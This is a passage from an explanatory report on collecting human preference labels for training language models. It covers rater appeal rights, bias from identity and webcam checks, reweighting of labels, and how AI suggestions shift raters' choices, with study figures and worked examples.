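A rater in the EU who believes a vendor has removed them by mistake can take several steps:

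1. Ask the vendor for its reasons and a review. Where the directive applies, the vendor must provide written reasons no later than the day the removal takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the removal violated the rater's rights, the vendor must reverse it or, where it can't, pay compensation.
2. Request a copy of the personal data behind the decision, such as logs, screenshots and detector scores. The GDPR normally gives the company a month to reply.
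3. Complain to the national data protection authority, which costs nothing. The CNIL made 14 decisions in 2025 over failures to comply with requests for access, deletion or an end to processing.
4. Go to court. Under the directive, unions and other representatives can bring a case on the rater's behalf, and judges can order the vendor to disclose confidential evidence while protecting its secrecy. A vendor could then show a judge a failed trap question without revealing it to other raters.

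These steps are slow compared with most rating projects. At the $400 a week in the earlier example, a rater would lose $800 during a two-week review, a third of the pay for a six-week project. Regulators take much longer. The CNIL received the complaints about the real estate company in 2022 and fined it in December 2024, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

Contractors in the United States often have no recourse beyond the vendor's appeal process and the terms of their contract. An Illinois rater could sue over a face scan taken without a release, but the state's biometric law gives no remedy for a mistaken accusation of using a chatbot. In Kenya, a rater can complain to the Data Commissioner, who has 90 days to complete an investigation.

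## Who leaves the rater pool when checks are added

Raters removed by mistake can try to appeal, but other people leave before rating anything because they can't or don't want to meet a requirement. If the people who leave judge answers differently from those who stay, adding a check changes the preferences in the data, even if it catches every chatbot user.

### Unable, unwilling or wrongly removed

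Published drop-out figures mostly cover requirements for documents, cameras and appointments, so many entries in this table are inferences from what people must do to meet each requirement.

| Requirement | Who can't meet it | Who may refuse | Who may be wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | People without a current document from the country where they live | People who fear a data breach | People who have changed their name or appearance |
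| Webcam | People without a working camera | People who don't want anyone to film them | People who can't turn their head as instructed |
| Private room | People who share a room or look after children | People who don't want to show their home | Raters whose relatives walk into view |
| Recent computer | People who have only a phone or an old laptop | People who won't install monitoring software | Raters whose connection keeps failing |
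| Fluent English | People who would rate well in another language | Probably few | Fluent speakers of another variety of English |
| Credential | Self-taught specialists | People who don't want a vendor to contact their employer | Holders of foreign degrees that a reviewer doesn't recognize |
| Being watched | People whose screens show other clients' confidential work | People who value their privacy | Raters whose ordinary habits look suspicious |

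Raters who can't comply with a check need another way to prove the same thing, while those who refuse might accept a less intrusive check. Raters who were wrongly removed need a way to appeal. A vendor that records only "failed verification" can't tell which remedy would help.

### People without documents

Prolific asks for an unexpired identity document, normally from the person's country of residence, and a selfie video, according to its *Verifying your identity FAQ*. Someone without a working camera can borrow a phone. Anyone who fails the checks can't have a participant account. If Prolific closes an account for this reason, its owner may not open another.

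In the United States, Prolific accepts passports, driving licences and state identity cards. Hanmer and Novey estimated how many citizens of voting age lack such documents, using a large national survey from 2020. The table gives their results from Hanmer and Novey (2023), in *Who Lacked Photo ID in 2020?*

| Group | No current driving licence | No current government photo ID |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 3% |
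| Aged 18–19 | 39% | 15% |
| Aged 65 or older | 8% | 1.7% |
| Income below $30,000 | 30% | 9% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 6% | About 2% |
| No high school degree | 34% | 10% |
| Graduate degree | 4% | Under 1% |
| Permanently disabled | Over 30% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 24% | 6.1% |
| Black | 21% | 6.2% |
| White | 8% | 2.3% |

The second column matters more for a vendor that accepts any government photo ID. Some of the people counted would never have applied for rating work, so the loss from a rater pool may be smaller. But the survey covered only citizens, and immigrants may have trouble with a rule about which country issued the ID. Prolific also requires British residents who use most types of foreign document to prove their immigration status.

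Country of residence excludes far more people. Prolific lists 40 supported countries, which do not include India or any country in Africa. It sometimes invites people from elsewhere, but a developer that recruits only through Prolific's normal process will get no ratings from residents of Nairobi or Mumbai, even those willing to prove who they are.

### People who decline

The clearest measurement of refusal comes from a study of age checks rather than paid rating. For *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed ads on Reddit, Meta's platforms and an adult advertising network for a study of adult-rated romantic films. They randomly assigned 1,635 people to different age checks, which looked real but sent no documents or pictures to anyone.

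| Check | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Age estimate from an email address | 86% |
| Age estimate from a picture of the face | 51% |
| Photograph of an identity document | 23–27% |
| Identity document and a liveness check | 18% |

Promising to use the data only for the age check, or to delete it afterwards, made no significant difference. The drop from 23% to 18% when the researchers added a liveness check could also be due to chance, since each group had only a few hundred people.

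These people had little reason to continue, and some may not have wanted their name linked to such films. A rater who expects $20 an hour for several weeks has much more reason to comply, so a vendor should expect far higher completion. Raters who need the income least would be the most likely to leave.

Webcams also put many people off. *Are People Who Agree to Think Aloud Different?*, by Sauro and Lewis, reports that 48% of 1,216 online panel members said they would share their webcam and microphone in a paid follow-up study. The share was 49% in the United States and 37% in the United Kingdom. People under 35 made up 64% of those who refused but only 39% of those who later completed a session. Differences by gender, education and income were not statistically significant. Young people may therefore be more likely to refuse a camera as well as to lack a document.

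Höhne found that members of a German panel were more willing to have a recorded interviewer read them questions than to record themselves answering. This suggests people object more to being filmed than to watching video.

Some people also drop out when a check requires an appointment. Hupp, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Participating in Video Survey Interviews*, found that about 10% of the people they invited to a live video interview booked one, and about half of those turned up. Almost everyone who started finished, so roughly 5% of those invited took part. Booking rates differed widely between the two sources of participants. The data date from November 2019 to March 2020, when fewer people were used to video calls.

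Low attendance at supervised sessions could distort the baseline that a developer uses to estimate contamination. If the raters who attended matched the reference model on 67% of pairs, instead of the 70% in the earlier example, the estimated contamination share would rise from 20% to 29% even though no rater had behaved differently.

### When honest people refuse

Mercer (2026), in the Pew Research Center report *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, gives vendors a reason not to treat refusal as a sign of guilt. In November 2024, Pew surveyed 11,114 American adults from an online marketplace, let everyone finish, and then worked out whom each of three screens would have removed.

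The first screen asked trap questions about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station. The second was Sentry, a CloudResearch product that asks a few short questions and examines the respondent's device and connection. The third asked for a name and address and looked for a match in a commercial database of registered voters.

Pew had no list of dishonest respondents, so it used indirect signs of poor data. One sign was answering "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. Another was the order effect, the extra share of people who choose an option when it comes first.

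| Screen | Share removed | Ten or more "yes" answers among those left | Average order effect among those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points |
| Sentry | 48% | 2% | 4 points |
| Voter database | 64% | 12% | 9 points |

The strictest screen made the data worse. When asked for their name and address, 51% of respondents refused, and only 3% of them answered "yes" ten or more times, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some dishonest respondents also gave details that produced a match, possibly someone else's. The results may not carry over exactly to rating, where a vendor knows more about its raters, but they show that a check can remove careful people at a higher rate than careless ones.

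Sentry improved the data but may have removed many honest people. About a third of the whole sample failed its check of written answers, while Pew classified only 12% of answers to its open question as problematic. The questions were different, so the gap doesn't prove that Sentry removed honest people.

Trap questions flagged self-described Hispanic respondents 22 percentage points more often than white respondents, and Sentry flagged them 19 points more often. Mercer attributes this largely to dishonest respondents who claim to belong to groups that researchers want. A vendor seeing the same pattern couldn't tell from the flags alone whether it was catching impostors or rejecting real members of the group.

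Language tests can likewise exclude honest raters. The Association for Psychological Science reports that when Litman's team showed pictures of everyday objects to Mechanical Turk workers with a history of poor data, 96% used the Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. This is good evidence of where a group of accounts comes from, but using the test to screen individuals would also flag an honest rater who grew up in Chennai and lives in Chicago. AI-text detectors may exclude still more people who write in a second language.

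### How preferences vary between people

Losing a group changes preference data only if its members would have chosen differently. PRISM, the public ratings dataset mentioned earlier, links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models and rated their answers.

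The models' rankings changed with the people rating them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, LLaMA-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these changes may be noise, since random samples of 100 people also produced very different rankings. Topic also mattered. The model Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when participants could discuss anything.

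Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew groups of 100 people from the British and American samples, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how much other people liked that model. When only white Americans chose, the average rating across the whole American sample was slightly higher than when a representative group chose, but non-white people were worse off. A check that drove out mostly non-white raters could therefore raise a developer's average score and hide the harm to non-white people. Even the most popular model was the first choice of at most 45% of the people who saw it beside others.

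Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests. The answers reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. In every country, most people were near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned each way on both dimensions studied. A check could therefore remove the people on one side even if the country quota were still met.

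The researchers also gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of the people's scores. If checks drive out raters with more traditional values, the remaining labels will look more like a chatbot's, and any labels copied from chatbots will probably add to that shift.

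The Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons of answers that a model wrote to differ in values. The comparisons come from five countries, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. This balance applies to the people who take part, so a developer who added a demanding identity check to the same design would need to balance the samples again afterwards.

### How far the average can move

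Suppose half the pool prefers answer A 70% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, so the average is 55%. If 90% of the first group and 60% of the second pass verification, the first group grows from 50% to 60% of the pool. The average becomes

0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.58

The shift of three percentage points is the 10-point change in the first group's share multiplied by the 30-point gap between the groups' preferences. Under the mixture formula, leaving 10% contamination in place would cause the same shift if a model picked A 85% of the time. In that case, a developer whose checks removed all the contamination but changed the rater pool this much would replace one error with another of the same size.

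A check that misses copiers does worse. The average would be 59% if the check removed half the contamination, and 61% if it removed none, as an identity check might.

The errors can also cancel. If the first group had the 60% pass rate, the average among unaided raters would be 52%, and 10% contamination would bring it back to about 55%, giving the developer the right figure by accident. Something similar happened in Pew's survey. Before any screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied at 48%, and Trump's true share was two points higher. Every screen moved the estimate further from the result, to a Harris lead of between three and seven points. Mercer suggests that dishonest respondents tended to claim they had voted for the winner, which had hidden an excess of Harris supporters among the honest ones.

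The size of the shift depends on the ratio between the pass rates, so pass rates of 30% and 20% would move the average as far as 90% and 60%. Lack of documents alone would usually move it much less. About 91% of Americans with incomes below $30,000 have photo ID, compared with 98% of those with incomes above $50,000. If the two groups passed at those rates, the average would move by only half a point. Refusals and strict exclusion rules are a greater risk.

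The 30-point gap is also probably larger than the gap between demographic groups on most requests. Trained writers and lay readers differed by that much over prompted models' prose. With a 10-point gap, the same pass rates would move the average by one point.

Reassuringly, Moniz et al. (2024), in *Generalizing toward Nonrespondents*, found that the effects measured in survey experiments were broadly similar for eager and reluctant participants. However, an experiment compares two versions of a question, so a bias that affects both equally cancels out. A single preference share involves no such comparison, so the bias remains.

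### Other ways to verify

Vendors have good reasons to keep some checks. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which Prolific funded, found that the gap in human data quality between types of platform was several times larger than the effect of AI agents or of people using models to improve their answers. But vendors don't have to demand the same proof from everyone.

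In *How Standard Approaches to ID Verification Bias Survey Data*, Enns (2026) proposes asking for identity documents only when an account looks suspicious, for example when several people answer surveys on one tablet. Otherwise, his company, Verasight, relies on phone checks, lists of verified addresses and consistency across surveys. Verasight competes with panels that check everyone's ID. Enns says that people who already know the company are more willing to send a document, but he gives no figures. He also cites a study commissioned by Prolific that found almost no bots in Verasight's data, but that study doesn't show how many people use someone else's account.

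His approach would spare most raters, but it would burden people who share a computer or an internet connection, including families, students and library users. A phone check restricted to major American carriers also excludes people who use other carriers.

Askable, which pays people to take part in research, lets them verify themselves with either a face check or an identity document. Pulse Labs lets people who decline ID verification join some of its studies (*Why is ID verification needed?*). A rating vendor could likewise give unverified raters less sensitive projects and mark their labels, so that developers could analyse those labels separately.

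Easier checks aren't necessarily less intrusive. The email check that 86% of people completed in the age experiment was said to look at their employer, mortgage, credit cards and education records, according to a presentation by Scheffler, one of the researchers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) cites reports that checks against commercial and government records wrongly reject more than 10% of people, and considers these checks fairly easy to pass with someone else's date of birth, address and Social Security number.

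### Quotas and reweighting

A quota reserves a fixed number of places for each group. In the example, a developer who wanted 100 verified raters from each half of the pool would need to invite about 111 people from the first and 167 from the second. Quotas also make it more profitable to claim to belong to a scarce group. An identity document can confirm someone's age and country, but usually not their education or ethnicity.

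Reweighting costs less because the developer uses the raters it already has. Each label from the first group gets a weight of 0.50/0.60 = 0.83, and each from the second gets 0.50/0.40 = 1.25. When training a reward model, the developer multiplies each label's loss by its weight. The weighted average returns to 55%, with little loss of precision. If the second group had shrunk to 10% of the pool, its labels would need a weight of 5, and 10,000 weighted labels would be about as informative as 3,600 unweighted ones.

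This correction assumes that the members of a group who stayed are typical of those who left. Suppose that the 60% of the second group who passed verification prefer A half the time, while the 40% who left prefer it only a quarter of the time. The group's average is still 40%, but the developer sees only the 50% among those who stayed. The pool's average would be 62% without weights and 60% with them, compared with a true figure of 55%.

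Weighting can increase an error. Verasight gives the example of a political survey in which the less educated people who take part are much more interested in politics than those who don't. Weighting by education gives these unusually interested people more influence. Suppose half the population is less educated, and 40% of this group and 50% of the rest are interested in politics, so 45% are interested overall. If less educated people are 30% of the sample and 70% of them are interested, while the other participants are typical of their group, the survey's estimate is 56% before weighting and 60% after.

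Pew weighted the people left after each screen to match the population by age, sex, education, ethnicity and region. The voter database screen still gave worse data than no screening. Weighting also can't recover a group with no members in the pool, such as residents of a country that a vendor doesn't support.

A developer can find out who its checks remove by copying Pew's design. It could pay applicants for a small batch of ratings before verifying them, then compare the labels of those who pass with the labels of those who don't. In the first example, passers would choose A 58% of the time and leavers 46%. If these were the rates at which raters chose the longer of two answers, about 720 labels, one per rater, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some of the money would go to fraudsters, and a difference might reflect their careless clicking instead of honest people's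 tastes. To tell these apart, the developer could ask those who left why they did and offer them another way to verify.

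## Allowing, disclosing and modelling AI assistance

Most checks on raters enforce a ban on language models, so a developer who lifts the ban needs fewer checks. The developer can let raters use models and ask them to disclose when they do, or give every rater the same assistant and measure how it changes their choices. Researchers disagree about which policy is right. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 120 researchers about written answers from crowdworkers. Fourteen said workers should never use a model, 61 would accept it for some purposes, and 40 saw a place for unrestricted use, mostly in studies of how people use models.

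### The case for each policy

A ban makes most sense when the developer wants to know what people like or value. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-AI Complementarity* that humans are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. If most readers prefer the plainer of two poems, a chatbot that picks the other one has misjudged their preference, even if its reasons sound good.

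Unaided judgments are also useful on questions that have a right answer, because people and models make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers to 3,957 questions from 416 people on Prolific. On 12.7% of the questions, groups of three unaided people were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong. Errors by people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for errors by Claude Sonnet and Gemini. A rater who copies a chatbot's answers no longer adds information that the model lacks.

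Banning AI assistance does not make human choices stable. After most of his participants failed to notice that he had swapped their choices, Wu recommended changing how developers ask for preferences, for example by having raters state their criteria before they commit to an answer. Developers could do this with or without a ban.

The best argument for disclosure is that it gives honest raters no reason to hide their use of AI. Someone who writes in a second language could have a chatbot correct a rationale and say so, and 22 of the 120 researchers accepted this kind of polishing. Velutharambath and colleagues advise giving workers examples of allowed and forbidden uses, then recording which tool they used, what it did and how much they relied on it. The team would still log behaviour on the page, but to help interpret answers, not to exclude people. The policy depends on honest reports,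 but in the prevention experiment described earlier, most people with near-certain signs of model use denied it even though their pay was not at risk.

Giving raters an AI assistant makes sense for work they can't check alone, such as long documents, code and obscure facts. The developer chooses the model, controls what it displays and stores every suggestion, so the record doesn't depend on raters' memories. But the developer has to build the tool, and raters can still open a different chatbot on their phones.

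### What suggestions did to people's labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how people review a model's suggestions. The published paper reports 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations, while a preprint reports 410 annotators. Annotators read excerpts from recorded community conversations, one set about Covid-19 vaccination in New York and one from Boston, and marked which themes from a fixed list appeared in each excerpt. Five people judged each excerpt.

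Some annotators worked without help. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as a line of text, a line of text that named AI as the source, or highlighted options on the page. Another group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model.

On the New York excerpts, annotators with GPT-4's suggestions took an average of 66 to 79 seconds, compared with 54 for unaided annotators. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain some of the difference. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task.

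Seeing GPT-4's suggestions changed the annotators' labels far more than their speed. The share of GPT-4's themes that a majority of the five annotators chose rose from 40% without the suggestions to 81–87% with them. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to 28–38%, and was highest when the page highlighted the suggestions in advance.

This changed the findings as well as the agreement figures. Unaided majorities found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four of the 200 New York excerpts, and majorities who had read GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19. GPT-4 also looked much more accurate, with an F1 score of 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had read its suggestions. A developer who compares models on assisted preference labels could likewise inflate the score of whichever model supplied the help.

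The failure rate on simple comprehension questions did not change significantly, so an ordinary attention check would not have revealed the shift. The annotators were crowd workers doing a deliberately ambiguous task, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that specialists might resist suggestions more. The annotators did not compare pairs of model answers, as preference raters do. In preference rating, a single suggested verdict covers the whole task, so it may be even easier to adopt.

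### Accuracy and over-reliance

Where a question has a right answer, researchers can measure whether assistance improves judgment. They also measure over-reliance, which is accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. Both depend on how often the model is right:

change in accuracy = p × gain when the model is right − (1 − p) × loss when it is wrong

Here p is the share of questions the model gets right. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In the first, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. In the second, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

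| Assistance | Overall accuracy | When the model was wrong | When the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Subtasks | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of questions, so the formula gives 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, a loss of 0.8 points. At those rates of gain and loss, the candidate answers would have helped only if the model had been right on more than about 69% of questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors.

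The questions included 800 preference pairs, so this is some of the most direct evidence on assisted preference rating. The reference label for each pair was the choice of the person who had taken part in the original conversation. When Claude Sonnet's leading candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, only 16% of the raters who picked from the list chose the right one. The raters' page left out some earlier parts of the conversation, so some of their disagreement with the reference may be due to missing context.

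Assistance works better on some tasks than others. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) selected 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. Showing raters its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose 17.4 points when the suggestions were correct and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when they were not.

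Splitting the question into subtasks added 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 on factual searches, but nothing when raters had to judge whether an AI was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues think the subtasks drew raters' attention to the topic of the conversation and away from the AI's behaviour.

The information an AI assistant displays also affects raters' accuracy. Jain and colleagues showed separate groups of raters different parts of an AI fact-checker's output, and analysed 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Unaided raters correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences that the fact-checker got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Raters who saw only its search results and quotations from web pages scored 79.3% and 64.0%. Those who also saw its reasoning and verdict scored 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it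 was wrong.

In a later round, the same pool of raters had become better at the task, and the evidence no longer helped them. A display that included the verdict and a confidence score now made them less accurate than unaided raters. A developer who supplies an assistant would therefore have to measure its effect again as raters gain experience.

Developers can also collect answers from people and models separately and combine them afterwards. Jain and colleagues accepted the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise used the majority verdict of unaided raters. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the fact-checker alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters saw the evidence. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points from similar routing, and Shi and colleagues lost an average of 0.3 points compared with whichever source was better, because models were often confident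 when they were wrong. Keeping the answers separate still lets the developer reuse the human labels if it finds a better rule for combining them.

### A dataset that combines human and model labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2*, which introduces a family of open reward models, describes which of its preference labels came from people and which from models. The dataset has 40 million pairs, taken mostly from public collections. The written protocol lets human annotators use search engines and language models but forbids relying fully on a model for the label. Annotators must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run code to check that it works. They make the final judgment, and the paper calls the result human annotation, although it can include model-assisted rating.

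The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. Human annotators made the "gold" labels, and a group of language models made the "silver" ones. In each round, the developers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. They then searched a pool of public pairs, whose existing labels they had not verified, for ones similar to those the reward model had got wrong. The language models relabelled these pairs, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide.

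The second stage used no human annotators. The developers kept a pair's existing label when their best reward model was confident about it, and used language models to examine other pairs. They also used a reward model trained only on human-verified labels as a second filter. They trained the final models on the remaining 26 million pairs.

They measured how well the reward models picked the better answer on seven public benchmarks. Their 8-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen3, averaged 79.3, and their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2. The best earlier open reward model in their comparison, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The paper reports that the human labels, the human-guided model labels and the annotation protocol were all important in tests that removed parts of the method.

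These scores are good evidence that a large mixed dataset can train a strong reward model, but they don't measure how often a chatbot changed an annotator's mind. If the annotators consulted models that shared an error with the labelling models, the gold labels would agree with the silver ones and the reward model would learn the error. A developer who copied the design could reduce this risk by having annotators make some of the gold labels under supervision, without a chatbot.

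### Measuring the pull of a suggestion

To correct for assistance, a developer needs to separate what the rater would have chosen alone from the effect of the suggestion. The Bradley–Terry model extends easily to do this:

log-odds of choosing A = h + β × T × s

Here h is the rater's own preference for A over B, measured in the same units as the score gap in the ordinary model. T is 1 if the rater saw a suggestion and 0 if not, and s is 1 if the suggestion was A and −1 if it was B. The coefficient β measures how strongly suggestions shift raters' choices toward the suggested response.

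If every rater sees a suggestion to choose A and 77% do so, the log-odds are 1.2. This is equally consistent with a mild preference for A and a strong pull from the suggestion (h = 0.2, β = 1), a strong preference for A and no pull (h = 1.2, β = 0), and a preference for B that the suggestion has reversed (h = −0.8, β = 2). More labels of the same kind can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing pairs on which the model suggests different answers doesn't help either, because models tend to suggest the answers that people already like.

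Random assignment solves the problem. The developer can proceed as follows:

1. Fix one version of the assistant and store its suggestion for every pair, whether or not anyone will see it.
2. Choose at random which raters see the suggestion for each pair.
3. Record the assignment, the suggestion, the choice and any other tool the rater reports using.
4. Estimate h from the raters who saw nothing, and β from the difference between the groups.
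5. Set T to 0 to predict what the assisted raters would have chosen alone.

If 55% of the raters who saw no suggestion chose A, h is 0.2. Subtracting that from 1.2 gives β = 1. The developer can use the same equation to train the reward model, so that the answers' scores reflect h and β captures the effect of the suggestion.

The number of labels needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% in how often raters match the model, a developer needs about 1,250 labels in each group, and more if each rater contributes many. The developer must also process both groups' answers in the same way. Shi and colleagues found that their software had discarded 25.8% of unaided answers on one dataset because of how people had formatted them, but only 0.08% of those from one assisted group. Until they corrected this error, it accounted for most of the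 apparent benefit of assistance. Their records also don't establish that they assigned people to conditions at random, so their comparisons can't prove that assistance caused the remaining differences.

The equation assumes that β is the same for all raters and pairs. A developer can instead estimate it separately for each type of rater and each type of pair. Private chatbot use is harder to handle, because raters in the unaided group who consult a model will resemble the assisted group and make the estimate of β too small.

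### Recording a choice before the advice

A rater can also choose alone, lock the choice, see the AI's suggestion and then decide whether to change it. The developer keeps both labels, so it still has an unaided one if the rater changes the choice. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people over-relied on AI advice less when they had to decide before seeing it.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a similar design with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They did this first alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's, and found that the expert's had slightly more weight. With equal weights, an expert who first said 40% and then saw 60% from the AI would settle on 50%.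 Experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure, and those with more experience relied on it less.

The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct first estimate for the AI's wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. Such inconsistency would matter even more for preference labels. In the small test described earlier, people made the same choice after three days in only 68% of comparisons, without any suggestion. A developer who uses this design therefore needs some raters to judge twice without advice.

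### Why disclosure does not measure the effect

A developer can't replace the experiment by comparing raters who say they used a model with those who say they didn't, because the two groups may have had different preferences from the start. The table shows two illustrative situations that would produce identical records.

| | Disclosers already share the model's taste | Disclosers are like everyone else |
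|---|---|---|
| Disclosers' match with the model if unaided | 80% | 65% |
| Effect of assistance | 5 points | 20 points |
| Disclosers' observed match | 85% | 85% |
| Other raters' observed match | 65% | 65% |

The developer sees only the last two rows, so it can't tell whether assistance moved raters by five points or 20, or how much to correct their labels. The difference between the groups is plausible. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with a more favourable view of AI left more errors uncorrected when they checked tables of emissions data that an AI had filled in. Such people may also be more willing to use a model and to admit it.

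Comparing each rater's assisted labels with the same rater's unaided ones controls for differences between raters but not between the pairs they label. Suppose a rater working alone agrees with the model on 80% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. If the rater asks for help only with the hard pairs, and that help raises agreement on them to 75%, agreement would be lower on assisted pairs (75%) than on unaided ones (80%), even though assistance increased it by 15 points on the hard pairs.

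A developer who doesn't want to force a model on anyone can randomize the offer of one. If 60% of raters with the offer use a model, 10% of those without it use one anyway, and the first group matches the model on 76% of pairs and the second on 71%, the estimated effect of use is

(76 − 71) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 10 points

This estimate applies to raters who used a model because it was offered, and assumes that the offer changed their labels only through that use. Disclosure still matters because the developer needs to know how many raters in each group used a model. If 30% of raters without the offer had actually used one, the true effect would be about 17 points.

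### Can developers separate fact from value?

One option is to let raters use language models for questions of fact but not for questions of value. This works when one answer in a pair contains a wrong date, or when two poems differ only in style, but many pairs involve both kinds of question.

Suppose someone with slightly raised blood pressure asks a chatbot what to do. Answer A recommends medication now and accurately describes the risks of waiting. Answer B recommends three months of diet and exercise and understates those risks. The raters dislike the idea of daily tablets, which shifts their preference towards B by 0.8 in log-odds. Knowing that A is the accurate answer would shift it towards A by 1.0, but they can't tell which answer is accurate.

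| What raters see | Log-odds of choosing A | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | −0.8 | 31% |
| Evidence that A is accurate | 0.2 | 55% |
| The same evidence and a verdict for A | 1.2 | 77% |

The rise from 31% to 55% corrects a factual mistake, and most developers would want it. The further rise to 77% comes from raters deferring to a model on a question that also involves how people feel about medication. Someone who saw only the assisted labels could not separate the two effects. A developer could estimate each one by randomly assigning raters to the three conditions.

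Evidence can influence raters' values even without a verdict. An assistant that lists the risk of a stroke but omits the side effects of the tablets leads raters towards A without stating anything false. Presenting both sides may also change raters' views. On one set of questions in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, reading model-written arguments both for and against an answer lowered people's average rating of its plausibility in 44% of cases and raised it in 11%.

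A developer can split the task instead of the dataset. Raters could first check specific claims with the assistant's evidence, then close the assistant and choose the answer they would prefer to receive. The questions in the first part need to be ones that evidence can settle, such as "Does the answer warn that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure?" A question like "Is this advice safe?" is less suitable because it depends on how much risk is acceptable, and the physicians in the earlier study of treatment choices often disagreed about the same case.
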